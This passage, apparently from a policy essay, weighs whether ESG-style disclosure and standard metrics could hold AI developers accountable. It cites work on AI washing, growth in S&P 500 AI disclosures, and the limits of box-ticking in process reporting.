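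Other critics doubt the ESG model itself. *The unsuitability of existing regulations to reach sustainable AI (2026)* discusses using the EU's sustainability directive to reveal AI's environmental impact, but considers the quality and completeness of the resulting information uncertain. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy (2026)* compares exaggerated claims about AI with greenwashing, in which companies overstate how green they are, and treats both as attempts to gain legitimacy. The paper covers companies that exaggerate their use of AI, but a developer could also exaggerate its safety work to gain legitimacy.

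The amount of disclosure is a poor guide to its effect. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies with AI disclosures rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025, but she still sees a large gap between companies' policies and what they do.

Supporters of standard metrics can reply that such metrics are meant to fix vagueness. Katie Couric Media's *Companies Are Hyping AI the Same Way They Talked Up Sustainability* says that in the early 2000s every company measured sustainability in its own way, which made greenwashing easy, and credits SASB and the Global Reporting Initiative with making comparison possible. That account is a little too optimistic, given how much ESG ratings still disagree. But the British companies that cut their emissions after a disclosure rule took effect show that reporting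 can accompany real change.

Box-ticking is probably a greater danger for descriptions of processes than for figures. A company can copy last year's paragraph about board oversight even if the board has stopped discussing safety. If its safety share has fallen, however, it must report the lower figure, lie, or reclassify some projects. An auditor might catch the lie or the reclassification by checking staff records and computing logs, but would find it much harder to prove that a board had stopped paying attention.
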